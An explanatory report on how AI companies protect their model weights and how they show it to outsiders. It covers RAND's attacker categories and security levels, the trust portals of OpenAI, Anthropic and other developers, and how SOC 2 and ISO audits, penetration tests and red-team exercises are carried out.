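# Trust portals and external security audits at AI companies

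## What is being protected, and from whom

A trust portal is a web page where a company lists its security certificates, audit reports and policies, some public and some available on request. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run such portals and point to them when customers or officials ask how well they guard their systems. The documents come mostly from outside checks. An accredited body may have certified that the company's security management meets an international standard. An accountant may have examined whether the company's controls worked over a set period. Controls are individual safeguards that can be checked, such as a rule that two people must approve access. Hired specialists may also have tried to break in. Any business that stores other people's data can buy these checks, but an AI company also has to protect the model itself from attackers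 that include foreign intelligence services.

### Model weights and where copies sit

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. For the leading models they fill terabytes of storage, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a May 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on protecting the weights because they are the product of the computing power, data and improvements in method that make a leading model expensive. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By December 2026 the Greek news site Protothema put the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions.

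A thief avoids that expense. According to RAND (2024), a thief would still need only two things. The first is computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The second is the architecture, the model's structure before training, which someone might infer from the weights. Some of a developer's safeguards, such as monitoring customers' requests, work only on the developer's own servers, so a stolen copy lacks them. Others are built into the weights, but *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, warns that a thief could remove them and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale.

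A company cannot simply lock the file in one vault, because it has to use it. RAND listed five environments in which weights need protection:

- the training cluster, where the weights take shape;
- the research environment, where staff adjust and study large trained models;
- internal deployment, for the company's own employees;
- the inference servers that run the model for paying customers over the internet;
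- the premises of other organisations that run the model themselves.

Cloud companies own many of the data centres that AI companies use, so AI companies rely on these partners for part of their physical security. Inference servers are especially hard to protect because they cannot be disconnected from the internet while customers expect the service to be online at all hours.

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a single poorly protected copy can undo an otherwise thorough defence. RAND listed "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the routes to the weights, a description that would fit a neglected backup or a researcher's leftover copy on a weaker server. RAND's list of urgent measures began with moving all copies onto a small number of monitored systems with restricted access, which few companies had done in 2024. An outsider who reads an audit of the training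 cluster learns little about the safety of the weights unless other audits cover the other places where copies are kept.

Theft of the weights is also irreversible. A company can cancel a stolen password or replace a stolen encryption key, but it cannot stop a thief from copying stolen weights, passing them on and running them on machines beyond its reach. The company may not even notice the theft, because the original file stays in place. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press accounts of leaks at Meta and the French company Mistral. This limits what a backward-looking audit can do. If an auditor finds in December that an access rule lapsed in May, the company can repair the rule, but nobody can retrieve weights stolen in between.

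### Losses of other kinds

The phrase "security incident" covers several events that call for different defences, and an audit can address only one of them.

Theft of customer data means the loss of users' conversations, files or payment details. It is also irreversible for the people it exposes, but the company can usually work out whom to warn, and the thief gets records rather than a working model. Tampering means altering the weights, or planting material in the training data, so that the model misbehaves. The company still has its model, but everyone who keeps using it is at risk until somebody notices and restores a clean version. Disruption takes the service offline and does most of its harm during the outage. RAND's 2024 study left out tampering, disruption and the misuse of legitimate accounts, so a company could score well on RAND's scale and still have serious weaknesses in all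 three.

Copying a model through its outputs is harder to classify. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) defines distillation as training a new model on the outputs of a more capable one. This requires no break-in, and an ordinary customer account may be enough. The copier gets an imitation without taking the weights, so controls on the weight file offer little protection. RAND nonetheless counted distillation among the attacks in its 2024 study, which covered "mimicry" as well as theft. The experts it consulted rated the method as difficult even for the strongest states, with a warning that this could change very fast. Two years later, RAND's researchers described distillation as a growing challenge and doubted that technical measures alone would remove the incentive.

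Know-how can also leak. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a company can keep its weights together on secured servers, but the techniques behind a model are spread across code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories, and can leak in a conversation. Someone who steals a technique still has to pay for a training run.

### Five kinds of attacker, five security levels

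How much protection the weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. It then set five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest category of attacker that a system at that level should stop. The categories are cumulative, so an OC4 attacker can do everything an OC3 attacker can.

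| Attacker category | Resources behind one operation | Typical examples | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, own tools | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority targets | SL2: can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
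| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: can likely thwart crime syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, the resources of a state | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
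| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The handful of operations that those states rank highest | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

RAND wrote that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" thwart the attacker, but for SL5, the highest level, it wrote only that someone could plausibly claim that the system does so.

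For each level, RAND set a benchmark listing the measures it considered roughly the minimum. At SL1, a company gets most of what it needs from commercial products and a reputable cloud provider. SL2 adds basic good practice across the company, but its threat model excludes insiders. SL3 includes them, so staff may access the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and the company needs two independent layers of defence. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) turns this level into a list of 262 controls. SL4 requires four layers, with some limits built into hardware, such as a cap on how fast data can leave the system. SL5 requires eight layers and a network with no outside connection except where the model has to serve users.

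In 2024 RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers could build inference centres at that level with proven technology. These centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. The report recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which are much narrower uses than a mass-market chatbot.

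To decide which measures belonged at which level, RAND's researchers first collected the ways in which someone might get at the weights. They arrived at 38 attack vectors in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, for instance through a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about;
- abusing credentials, often by tricking an employee;
- breaking the access control system itself;
- going around the main defences, as with the less secure copies above;
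- attacks specific to AI, including distillation;
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps or the analysis of a machine's electromagnetic emissions;
- physical intrusion, up to an armed break-in or a military takeover;
- the supply chain of equipment, code and vendors;
- human intelligence, meaning bribery, extortion or the planting of a job candidate.

Strong defenses against one category of threat do not make up for weak ones against another. For example, excellent software security does not protect against an engineer with access who takes a bribe.

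RAND estimated each kind of attacker's chance of success with each attack vector on a five-point scale. When it announced the study, RAND (2024) gave the example of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software. It estimated that an amateur would have a less than 20 percent chance of success and the most capable state more than 80 percent. In the full table, crime syndicates and insiders have a 60 to 80 percent chance.

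The 80 percent figure is the chance of completing one step that brings the attacker closer to the weights, which may fall far short of stealing them. The figures are for an average technology company with SL1 defences, so a better-guarded developer should do better. But each figure covers a single operation, and attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeded would be about 88 percent.

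The figures are also expert estimates, not measurements. RAND interviewed about 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, most of whom commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and it described the scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of their opinions. The evidence is weakest for the upper half of the scale, where the stakes are highest. The specialists agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals but disagreed about states. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also suspected that its estimates were too low, since most state operations never become public.

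RAND also did not design the levels for certification. It calls the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and says security teams should use them to inform their own judgement. When someone reports that a company "is at SL3", it matters who made that assessment and how.

### Being secure and showing it

A company with strong defences may have little evidence it can show outsiders, because some of the facts that would convince them would also help an attacker. RAND accepted that security teams hold information they cannot responsibly share, and under its SL4 benchmark, companies should treat details of the system guarding the weights as sensitive. Equally, a company can have a full set of certificates and a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server. The absence of a known theft is weak evidence that none took place, since according to RAND, most of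 the advanced groups that break into networks and stay there go undiscovered for years.

In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* noted that Reuters could not independently verify the report. Outsiders had no way to check how the assessors had reached their ratings.

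Evidence differs in how much an outsider has to take on trust. A company's own statement requires the most trust, because the company supplies the facts and chooses which ones to mention. Admissions are a partial exception, since a company gains little by inventing them. For example, Anthropic conceded in an August 2026 risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state-backed hackers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

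A certificate shows that someone other than the company has examined its security. The reader sees only the outcome, and has to trust that the certifier was competent and that the scope (the products, systems, places and period under review) included the systems that matter. An audit report also lists which controls the auditor tested and which failed. The reader still has to trust that the auditor was independent and chose suitable samples, and that the controls would stop a serious attacker.

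A penetration test, in which hired attackers try to break in, addresses that last question directly. If the testers get in, they have found a real weakness. If they fail, the reader learns that these people, with this budget and these agreed targets, did not succeed, which is little evidence that an intelligence agency with a year to try would also fail. Readers have to take the least on trust after an inspection with inside access, in which outside reviewers examine internal systems, question staff and follow up on what they find. Even then, readers rely on the reviewers' skill and freedom to publish. This ranking is rough, because a narrow inspection with secret results may be less useful to an outsider than a thorough public audit report.

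There are four views on how much of this evidence should be enough. Supporters of standard certificates hold that established audits, which apply the same tests to AI companies as to other businesses, give customers a sound and affordable basis for trust. A second group wants a company to show which attackers on a scale such as RAND's its defences would stop. A third argues that only reviewers who can see non-public systems and speak to staff can tell whether a company's claims are true. A fourth wants legal requirements so that companies cannot decide for themselves whether an audit takes place, what it covers and who learns the result.

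## Trust portals and the case for standard certificates

Supporters of standard certificates base their case on documents that AI companies already hold and show to customers through trust portals. Access to the more informative documents usually requires an account or a signed confidentiality agreement.

### What a visitor to OpenAI's portal can read

In mid-November 2026, OpenAI's *Trust Portal* displayed the prompt "Start your security review" and a welcome to users of ChatGPT's services, including the editions for large companies and universities. Below these, OpenAI listed eleven organisations, including Morgan Stanley, Moderna and the University of Oxford.

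Anyone could read two documents. The first was the certificate for OpenAI's security management, issued under the international standard ISO 27001. The second was the statement of applicability, in which a company states whether it applies each of the standard's reference controls. An outsider can learn more from the statement than from the certificate because the statement lists individual safeguards, but it does not show how well they work.

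OpenAI also claims to conform to three related standards: ISO 27017 for cloud services, ISO 27018 for personal data in public clouds and ISO 27701 for privacy management. It claims to meet PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, only for the parts of ChatGPT that process payments to merchants.

The most detailed document, the accountant's SOC 2 Type 2 report on OpenAI's controls, requires a login. The current report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, and its predecessor covered the first half of 2025, so together they span eighteen months without a gap. Outsiders can see these dates and the report's four subjects (security, availability, confidentiality and privacy) on the portal's front page, but not the auditor's name or findings. StackPosture's *OpenAI* (2026), a June entry on an anonymous website that tracks vendors' security claims, also lists a SOC 3 report, a shortened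 version for the public.

OpenAI restricts how customers who obtain the full report may use and share it. The software company Salesforce offers a copy of the 2025 report on its own compliance site, and the site's *SOC 2 Report* page sets out OpenAI's terms. Readers may use the report only to decide whether their company should use OpenAI's services. They may share it with colleagues who need it for that purpose and are bound to confidentiality, but they need OpenAI's written consent before showing it to almost anyone else. Under these terms, a customer's security team that found a serious gap could decline to buy or raise the matter with OpenAI, but could not publish what it had read.

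Auditors also limit who should read such reports. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, put its SOC 2 report, *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025), online even though the auditor, Insight Assurance, restricts its use to METR's management, current and prospective users and partners, their advisers, and regulators. Insight Assurance expects these readers to understand the audited system, the limits of internal controls, and the tasks that fall to the cloud provider and to users. A reader without that knowledge could easily take the auditor's opinion to cover more than it does.

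Outsiders learn even less about penetration tests. In its contract terms, *Security Measures*, OpenAI promises a test at least once a year and a summary on request. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2024) page offers one such summary, for a test that ran from 11 to 15 December 2023. It lists the tests performed and their scope but not the vulnerabilities found. OpenAI does invite outsiders, through its portal, to look for weaknesses under a bug bounty on the platform Bugcrowd. It pays them according to the severity of what they report and offers legal protection for good-faith testing.

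OpenAI lists the products its audits cover outside the portal, in *Product compliance status* (2026), a table from July. The table has eight business products, including Codex, the company's coding assistant, and the API, which lets other companies' software use the models. Six have ticks for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, and the other two have two ticks each. Two government editions have approvals from the state of Texas and from FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for cloud services. The consumer version of ChatGPT is not in the table.

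In October 2026, OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page gave a shorter list of products covered by the two ISO certificates. It included the API and the company and university editions of ChatGPT, but didn't mention Codex. OpenAI may have updated only one of the pages, but a buyer who cares about a particular product should check the certificate itself.

The same page lists two more credentials. ISO 42001 is a standard for how an organisation governs its AI systems, and OpenAI applies it to its consumer products and models as well as its business products. The other is Level 1 in the STAR registry, a public database of cloud companies' security controls. Level 1 is a self-assessment in which the company answers a standard set of questions with yes, no or not applicable. OpenAI acknowledges this in the badge on its page, but also describes its products as "evaluated" by the registry. In late August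 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) marked OpenAI's answers as "Deprecated". OpenAI had last renewed them in June 2025, and they had expired. The alliance, the non-profit that runs the registry, cautions that such a lapse does not necessarily mean that a company has stopped complying.

OpenAI's portal runs on SafeBase, a product of the compliance software firm Drata that many companies outside AI also use. The law firm Anderson Kill's *Trust Center*, for example, has the same search box and the same prompt to start a security review. A portal's appearance is therefore no evidence of how much a company has invested in security.

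### Anthropic's documents

Anthropic listed fewer credentials in late November 2026: ISO 27001, ISO 42001, SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 reports, and a configuration suited to health data under the American privacy law HIPAA. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. The list applies to commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API, and Anthropic covers consumer accounts in a separate article. Customers can request the documents through its trust portal.

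An outsider can check one of these credentials without relying on Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) named the issuer, Schellman Compliance, and Schellman's accreditor, the ANSI National Accreditation Board, when it announced its ISO 42001 certificate. It also posted the certificate on its portal. Anyone can search Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* by company name or certificate number to see whether a certificate is valid. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) show the same certificate from October 2025 onwards.

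StackPosture's *Anthropic* (2026), also from June, describes a portal hosted by the compliance software firm Vanta, with the SOC 2 report available under a confidentiality agreement. The tracker also found a public list of 18 subprocessors, outside firms that handle customers' data on Anthropic's behalf. Google, Amazon and Microsoft provided cloud infrastructure for all of Anthropic's products. The list shows buyers who else may hold their data, but not where the cloud companies keep copies of the model weights.

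### Other developers

Other companies give outsiders less information, or different kinds of it. xAI, which develops the Grok models, called itself "SOC 2 Type 2 compliant" in *Security* (2026), a help page from May. The page referred customers who had signed a confidentiality agreement to the company's trust center for current information on its certifications. By November the company was using the name SpaceXSI. Its public page, SpaceXSI's *Trust & Security*, says that it keeps security logs for 180 days, scans for vulnerabilities at least weekly, hires outside specialists to test its production application at least once a year, and runs a bug bounty through HackerOne. The text names no certificate, so an outsider can read more about what SpaceXSI does than about who has checked it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) include a self-assessment of Grok from January.

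The French developer Mistral says in *Do you have SOC2 or ISO27001 certification* that it has both, along with ISO 27701, and offers the reports on request. Its *Regulatory Compliance and Certification* pages also cover its data processing agreement, security measures and subprocessors.

This report's evidence on Google and Microsoft is second-hand. Contextual AI, a company that builds on Google Cloud, lists Google's certificates and says they apply to Google's own infrastructure. ThreatCluster's *Cloud Security Alliance Launches STAR for AI Level 2 Certification*, a news digest, names Microsoft and the software company Zendesk as the first two holders of a new certification for AI security in November 2025.

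| Company | Certificates and reports | Open to anyone | Date of copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type 2; ISO 27001, 27017, 27018, 27701 and 42001; PCI DSS for payments; STAR Level 1 | ISO 27001 certificate, statement of applicability, table of products in scope | July to November 2026 |
| Anthropic | SOC 2 Types 1 and 2; ISO 27001 and 42001 | ISO 42001 certificate; list of subprocessors, according to StackPosture | November 2026 (subprocessors: June) |
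| SpaceXSI (xAI) | SOC 2 Type 2; STAR self-assessment | Description of security practices | May and November 2026 |
| Mistral | SOC 2 Type 2; ISO 27001 and 27701 | Help pages on data agreement, security measures and subprocessors | September 2026 |
| Google (cloud service only) | SOC 2 and SOC 3, ISO 27017, PCI DSS and STAR, according to Contextual AI | Not checked | Undated |
| Microsoft | STAR for AI Level 2, according to ThreatCluster | Not checked | Undated; award of November 2025 |
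| Meta | Not checked | Not checked | None |
| DeepSeek (China) | Not checked | Not checked | None |

### From questionnaires to portals

Trust portals address a problem that cloud companies had before the current generation of AI. Large businesses want to know how a vendor protects the data they send it, and for years they usually asked by questionnaire. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) describes how every buyer questioned every vendor separately, so that a vendor could be asked the same questions a thousand times.

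The Cloud Security Alliance founded the STAR registry in 2013 so that a vendor could fill in one standard questionnaire and let all its potential customers consult the answers. The registry had 1,500 entries by November 2021, according to the Alliance, and more than 3,400 in May 2026, according to Security Boulevard. Portals apply the same idea to audit reports, certificates and policies. Vanta, which hosts such portals, still offers them alongside a tool that fills in security questionnaires automatically. The software company Ketryx says its own portal supports vendor reviews "with minimal back-and-forth".

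OpenAI's security compliance claims expanded between 2023 and 2026. In July 2023, its security page had one line on SOC 2, which covered only the API. OpenAI also mentioned a yearly penetration test of the API. It joined the STAR registry in April 2024. A later version of the security page extends SOC 2 to three business editions of ChatGPT. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* page still named only STAR and SOC 2, but by June 2026 OpenAI had added ISO 27001 and three related standards.

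Several of these additions match new lines of business. PCI DSS applies to the payments that ChatGPT now processes, and the federal approvals apply to the government editions. A longer list therefore shows that outsiders have examined more of the company's products, but it is weaker evidence that any one product's defences have improved.

### Whom the portals address

Portals are mainly for business customers worried about their own data. OpenAI welcomes visitors to its portal by saying it wants them to feel confident in its ability to protect their data. Its page for businesses lists the certificates alongside promises to encrypt customers' data and not to train on it by default. Mistral is more direct about the commercial purpose in its job advertisement *Security Compliance Specialist*. The person hired will work with the sales and marketing teams to find certifications that may help win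 customers, and will rank new ones by "business value, customer demand, implementation effort, and cost".

A hospital or bank has good reason to ask who can read its files, and the supplier has good reason to answer efficiently. But the theft of model weights could harm the developer, and perhaps the public, without affecting any customer's records, so a buyer's security team has little reason to ask about it. Anthropic has a separate website for wider concerns, the Transparency Hub, which it describes as a resource for users, policymakers and other interested parties. There, Anthropic (2026) reports on its voluntary commitments, including its policy on risks from more capable models. The company wrote that account itself, whereas outside auditors have checked much of what it shows its customers.

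### The case for certificates

The strongest argument for certificates is that they replace a company's own description of its security with the judgement of an outsider who applies published criteria. Every SOC 2 auditor works from criteria issued by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, so a company cannot write an easier set for itself. METR has about 30 staff, yet its auditor used the same security criteria that OpenAI's auditor has to use. Even in METR's report, where security is the only subject, the criteria cover management and training, risk assessment, physical and digital access, daily operations, changes to software, and several other areas.

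Professional rules require a SOC 2 auditor to be independent of the client and to gather enough evidence to support the opinion. METR's auditor affirms in a signed report that it met both requirements. For ISO certificates, an accreditation body also oversees the certifier. When Anthropic calls its ISO 42001 certificate "independent validation", it is relying on the reputation and accreditation of the certifier, Schellman, as well as its own word. Both the certifier and the auditor could lose business if they approved a system they had not properly examined.

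Even a thorough inspection can't show whether a company later neglects its controls, so a certificate would soon lose its value if the audit were not repeated. OpenAI commits in its contract terms to a SOC 2 audit every year, so if a control stops working, the failure should appear in the next report if the auditor tests it. Customers can also see when a company falls behind, as they could when OpenAI's STAR answers passed their expiry date.

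Shared reports also save buyers a great deal of effort. A small firm could not afford to send inspectors to OpenAI, and OpenAI could not admit inspectors from every customer. Instead, the supplier pays for one examination, and thousands of buyers can read the result. Public bodies can use these reports too. In April 2026, the Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) approved Claude for three years, and the accompanying service description states twice that Claude runs in an environment already assessed under SOC 2.

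Security Boulevard adds that standard disclosures let buyers compare vendors on the same terms. This is truer of full reports than of badges on a web page. According to METR's auditor, the client selects which criteria apply and states its own controls. METR's SOC 2 report is a Type 1 report that covers only security, as of one day in August 2025, while OpenAI's SOC 2 report covers four subjects over twelve months. A buyer who can read several vendors' reports can account for these differences, but someone who sees only xAI's statement that it is compliant cannot.

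Finally, supporters can argue that the audited controls stop common attacks. METR's commitments are typical: limit each person's access to what the job requires, scan for known weaknesses, watch for intruders, encrypt data and prepare for incidents. METR also reviews access rights every quarter, which should catch an account that a former employee could still use. Much of this is basic good practice that RAND expects at its second security level, and a company that neglected it would have little chance of stopping a foreign intelligence service. The companies' claims for their certificates are modest. OpenAI writes that its auditor confirmed its controls "align with industry standards", a claim about ordinary business security rather than any particular attacker.

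## How certification audits and security tests are carried out

OpenAI's statement that its controls align with industry standards is based on a SOC 2 Type 2 examination. Accountants carry out these examinations under rules written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and they follow the same steps at an AI company as at a payroll firm. ISO certifiers and penetration testers work differently, so a customer has to know who did the check and how much they examined.

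### A SOC 2 examination, from scope to opinion

A company's managers, not its auditor, decide what the audit will cover. *Management Responsibility in an Audit*, by the American audit firm Linford & Co, lists this among managers' duties before they engage an auditor. Managers usually choose one or more systems that provide a service and leave out the rest of the company. The US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) describes a broader alternative, SOC for Cybersecurity, also from the AICPA. This examination normally covers risk management across the whole organisation, including controls that suppliers operate, and anyone may read the auditor's report. OpenAI and Anthropic do not list it among their credentials.

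Managers also choose which subjects the audit covers. The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) covers the five named in its title. Processing integrity, the only one missing from OpenAI's report, concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time. The security criteria are common to all five subjects, so they apply whichever ones a company chooses. In *New SOC 2 Report Framework Addresses Emerging Risks*, the accounting firm CLA counts 33 common criteria and 61 in total.

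For each of its Trust Services Criteria, the AICPA lists "points of focus", features that a good set of controls would usually have. The company and its auditor may adapt these points or skip some of them. The AICPA updated the points of focus in 2022 without changing the criteria, according to Colby's *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (2023).

Many criteria also contain the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, these objectives come from the commitments the company makes to its customers in contracts, service agreements and public statements. The auditor therefore judges whether the controls are good enough to meet those commitments. If they don't include being able to stop a foreign intelligence service, the auditor has no such promise to test.

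Next, managers describe the system in writing. The AICPA has nine criteria for this description, and Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) highlights two that were then new. Managers must state their main commitments and disclose system incidents that resulted from faulty controls or seriously broke a commitment. This makes the description the first place for a customer to check for a break-in at the audited service, but it need not mention break-ins at systems it doesn't cover.

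The managers then sign an assertion that the description is accurate, that the controls were suitably designed, and that they worked throughout the period. The auditor gives an opinion on the same three claims.

The auditor judges a control's design by asking whether it would do its job if everyone followed it. For example, if two people must approve any access to a certain server, the auditor might check whether the software enforces the rule and whether an administrator could approve their own request. The auditor judges the control's operation by getting a list of everyone who received access during the period, picking a sample and checking each case for two approvals. Auditors also interview staff, watch them work and repeat some procedures themselves. Linford & Co warns that interviews and walkthroughs alone would not be enough to test every control.

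The auditor picks samples from a list the company supplies, so a server or account missing from the list won't appear in any sample. In *What AICPA's latest updates to SOC 2 guidance means*, the accounting firm Baker Tilly expects auditors to ask for better evidence that these lists are complete and accurate, because the AICPA has expanded its guidance on this point.

When an item in the sample fails, the auditor records an exception. A full Type 2 report lists each control, the auditor's test and the result. Managers may reply to the exceptions in a separate section at the end, according to the compliance software firm Strike Graph's *Demystifying the SOC 2 report*. They might explain, for example, that a former employee's account stayed open for nine days but nobody used it. The auditor's opinion does not cover these replies.

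Finally, the auditor gives one of four kinds of opinion. The same terms apply to company accounts, for which the US audit regulator defines them in PCAOB's *AS 3105*. Carried over to SOC 2, they mean roughly the following:

- unqualified: the managers' three claims hold in all important respects;
- qualified: the claims hold except for a problem that the auditor names;
- adverse: the claims do not hold;
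- disclaimer: the auditor could not get enough evidence to give an opinion.

An auditor can list several exceptions in a SOC 2 report and still give an unqualified opinion if the exceptions were minor or other controls made up for them. A company that receives a qualified opinion still has a SOC 2 report, so someone who sees only a badge on a portal can't tell whether the auditor found many exceptions or none.

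The auditor has to reach "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not certainty. Auditors of financial statements have to reach the same level, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026). In February 2026 the AICPA's standards board proposed stricter rules for how auditors evaluate evidence and look for signs of fraud, and asked for comments by the end of June.

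In a Type 1 examination, the auditor gives no opinion on whether the controls worked and lists no tests. A company with new policies can therefore get a Type 1 report before it has much of a record of following them. Google Cloud issues only Type 2 reports, according to its *SOC 2* page. A SOC 3 report, the short public version, includes the auditor's opinion on how the controls worked but not the tests or their results. Amazon Web Services (AWS) posts its SOC 3 report on its public website and keeps the SOC 2 report for customers who log in, as its *SOC FAQs* explain.

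### What customers and suppliers have to do

Even an unqualified opinion depends on work by people the auditor has not examined, including customers. A business that uses a model through an API typically has to keep its access keys secret, cancel the keys of staff who leave and decide which employees may use the service. Auditors call these tasks complementary user entity controls, and a careful buyer treats the list as instructions. If the customer neglects them, its data can leak even if every control the auditor tested worked.

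Other controls belong to suppliers, especially cloud companies. Managers can treat a supplier under what the Department of Labor calls the inclusive method or the carve-out method. Under the inclusive method, the description includes the supplier's controls and the auditor tests them. Under the carve-out method, managers name the supplier's services and the controls they expect it to have, but the auditor does not test those controls.

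Two companies outside the AI industry have put full Type 2 reports online that show this dependence. The privacy software company OneTrust relies on a supplier for cloud hosting and managed databases, and its *OT 2025 SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025) refers to complementary controls at that supplier. The British technology company ANS (2025) names Microsoft's Azure as its cloud host.

A reader who wants to know about the data centre, its guards and its machines also needs the supplier's own report. AWS issues a SOC 2 report twice a year, each covering twelve months. The edition announced in AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1 and 2 reports are now available* (2026) covers 188 services from April 2025 to March 2026. If an AI company used AWS and its own report ran from July 2025 to June 2026, a customer with both reports would still have no audited evidence on AWS for April to June 2026. Suppliers often cover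 such a gap with a letter from managers stating that nothing important has changed, but no auditor has tested that statement.

Carve-outs are reasonable, because it would be wasteful for hundreds of auditors to inspect the same data centre, and a cloud company would be unlikely to let them all in. But the reader then has to go from one report to the next, checking that each supplier's report covers the services and locations the AI company uses.

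### ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 certificates

An ISO 27001 certifier examines how a company manages security as a whole. Under the standard, the company decides which parts of the organisation to include, assesses the risks to its information, chooses controls to reduce them, checks whether the controls work and corrects what does not. An annex to the 2022 edition lists 93 reference controls, from background checks on staff to encryption. A company need not adopt all of them, but in its statement of applicability it lists the controls it has chosen and explains why it included them and why it left out any of the 93.

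The company also sets its own criteria for how much risk it will accept. A certifier can object if the company never considered the theft of a valuable file, or considered it and then ignored its own plan. Objecting is much harder if the company assessed the risk by a sound method and accepted it.

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors check whether the company is ready for stage 2, mainly by reading documents, including the scope, the risk assessment, the statement of applicability and internal audit reports. In stage 2, usually weeks or months later, they interview staff and examine samples of records to see whether people do what the documents describe.

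Auditors record any departure from the standard as a major or minor nonconformity. A nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can work as intended. The company must correct a major nonconformity, and the certifier must verify the correction, before the certifier can issue a certificate. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier can accept a plan to correct it. Someone at the certifier who was not on the audit team then decides whether to grant certification.

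A certificate is valid for three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit of parts of the system, and they carry out a fuller audit before the certificate expires. If they find serious problems that the company does not fix, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

Customers see less of a certification audit than of a SOC 2 examination. The certificate is usually a page or two long and lists the company's name, the scope, the standard and the dates. The auditors give their findings to the company, so a customer cannot learn which records they sampled or how many failed.

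ISO 42001 certification works in much the same way but covers how a company manages AI. The certifier checks, among other things, that the company has an AI policy, has made people responsible for it, and assesses how its systems could affect individuals and society. When Anthropic announced its certificate, it listed policies for ethical and secure development, testing and monitoring, information for users, and clear roles.

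The certifier does not certify that a particular model is safe, or try to break into the servers that hold it. Anthropic hoped the certificate would reassure the public of its "strong commitment to AI safety", which is a fair description because an orderly process makes a company more likely to notice a danger and deal with it. But two companies with equally orderly processes could still differ greatly in how dangerous their models are or how well they guard them.

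### Penetration tests, red team exercises and bug bounties

Auditors mostly examine records of what a company does, while penetration testers try to break into its systems. The testers and the company first agree on which applications and networks they may attack, which methods they must avoid and when they will work. The company often gives them user accounts or source code so that they do not spend the whole test uncovering information that a patient attacker would eventually find. Most tests last between a few days and a few weeks. The testers then report each weakness with a severity rating, and may return to check the fixes.

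The company gets the full report, and customers usually get a summary. The summary of OpenAI's December 2023 test shows that testers attacked certain systems but leaves out the findings, so customers cannot learn from it whether the testers got in, or how far. Salesforce refers readers who want an outside view of how OpenAI handles vulnerabilities to the SOC 2 report, for which an auditor examined the process for fixing them.

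That test took five working days, about as long as an amateur attacker has on RAND's scale. However, professional testers know more than an amateur and may start with inside information.

In a red team exercise, the attackers get a goal instead of a list of systems to test. The company might ask them to copy a particular file or take over an administrator's account, and let them choose the route. With permission, they may trick employees by email or telephone, or walk into an office. Only a few managers know about the exercise, so it also tests whether the security staff notice and respond to an attack. It takes longer than a test of listed systems, often several weeks or months. AI companies also use the term "red teaming" for attempts to make a model produce dangerous answers, but those attempts don't measure the security of the company's network.

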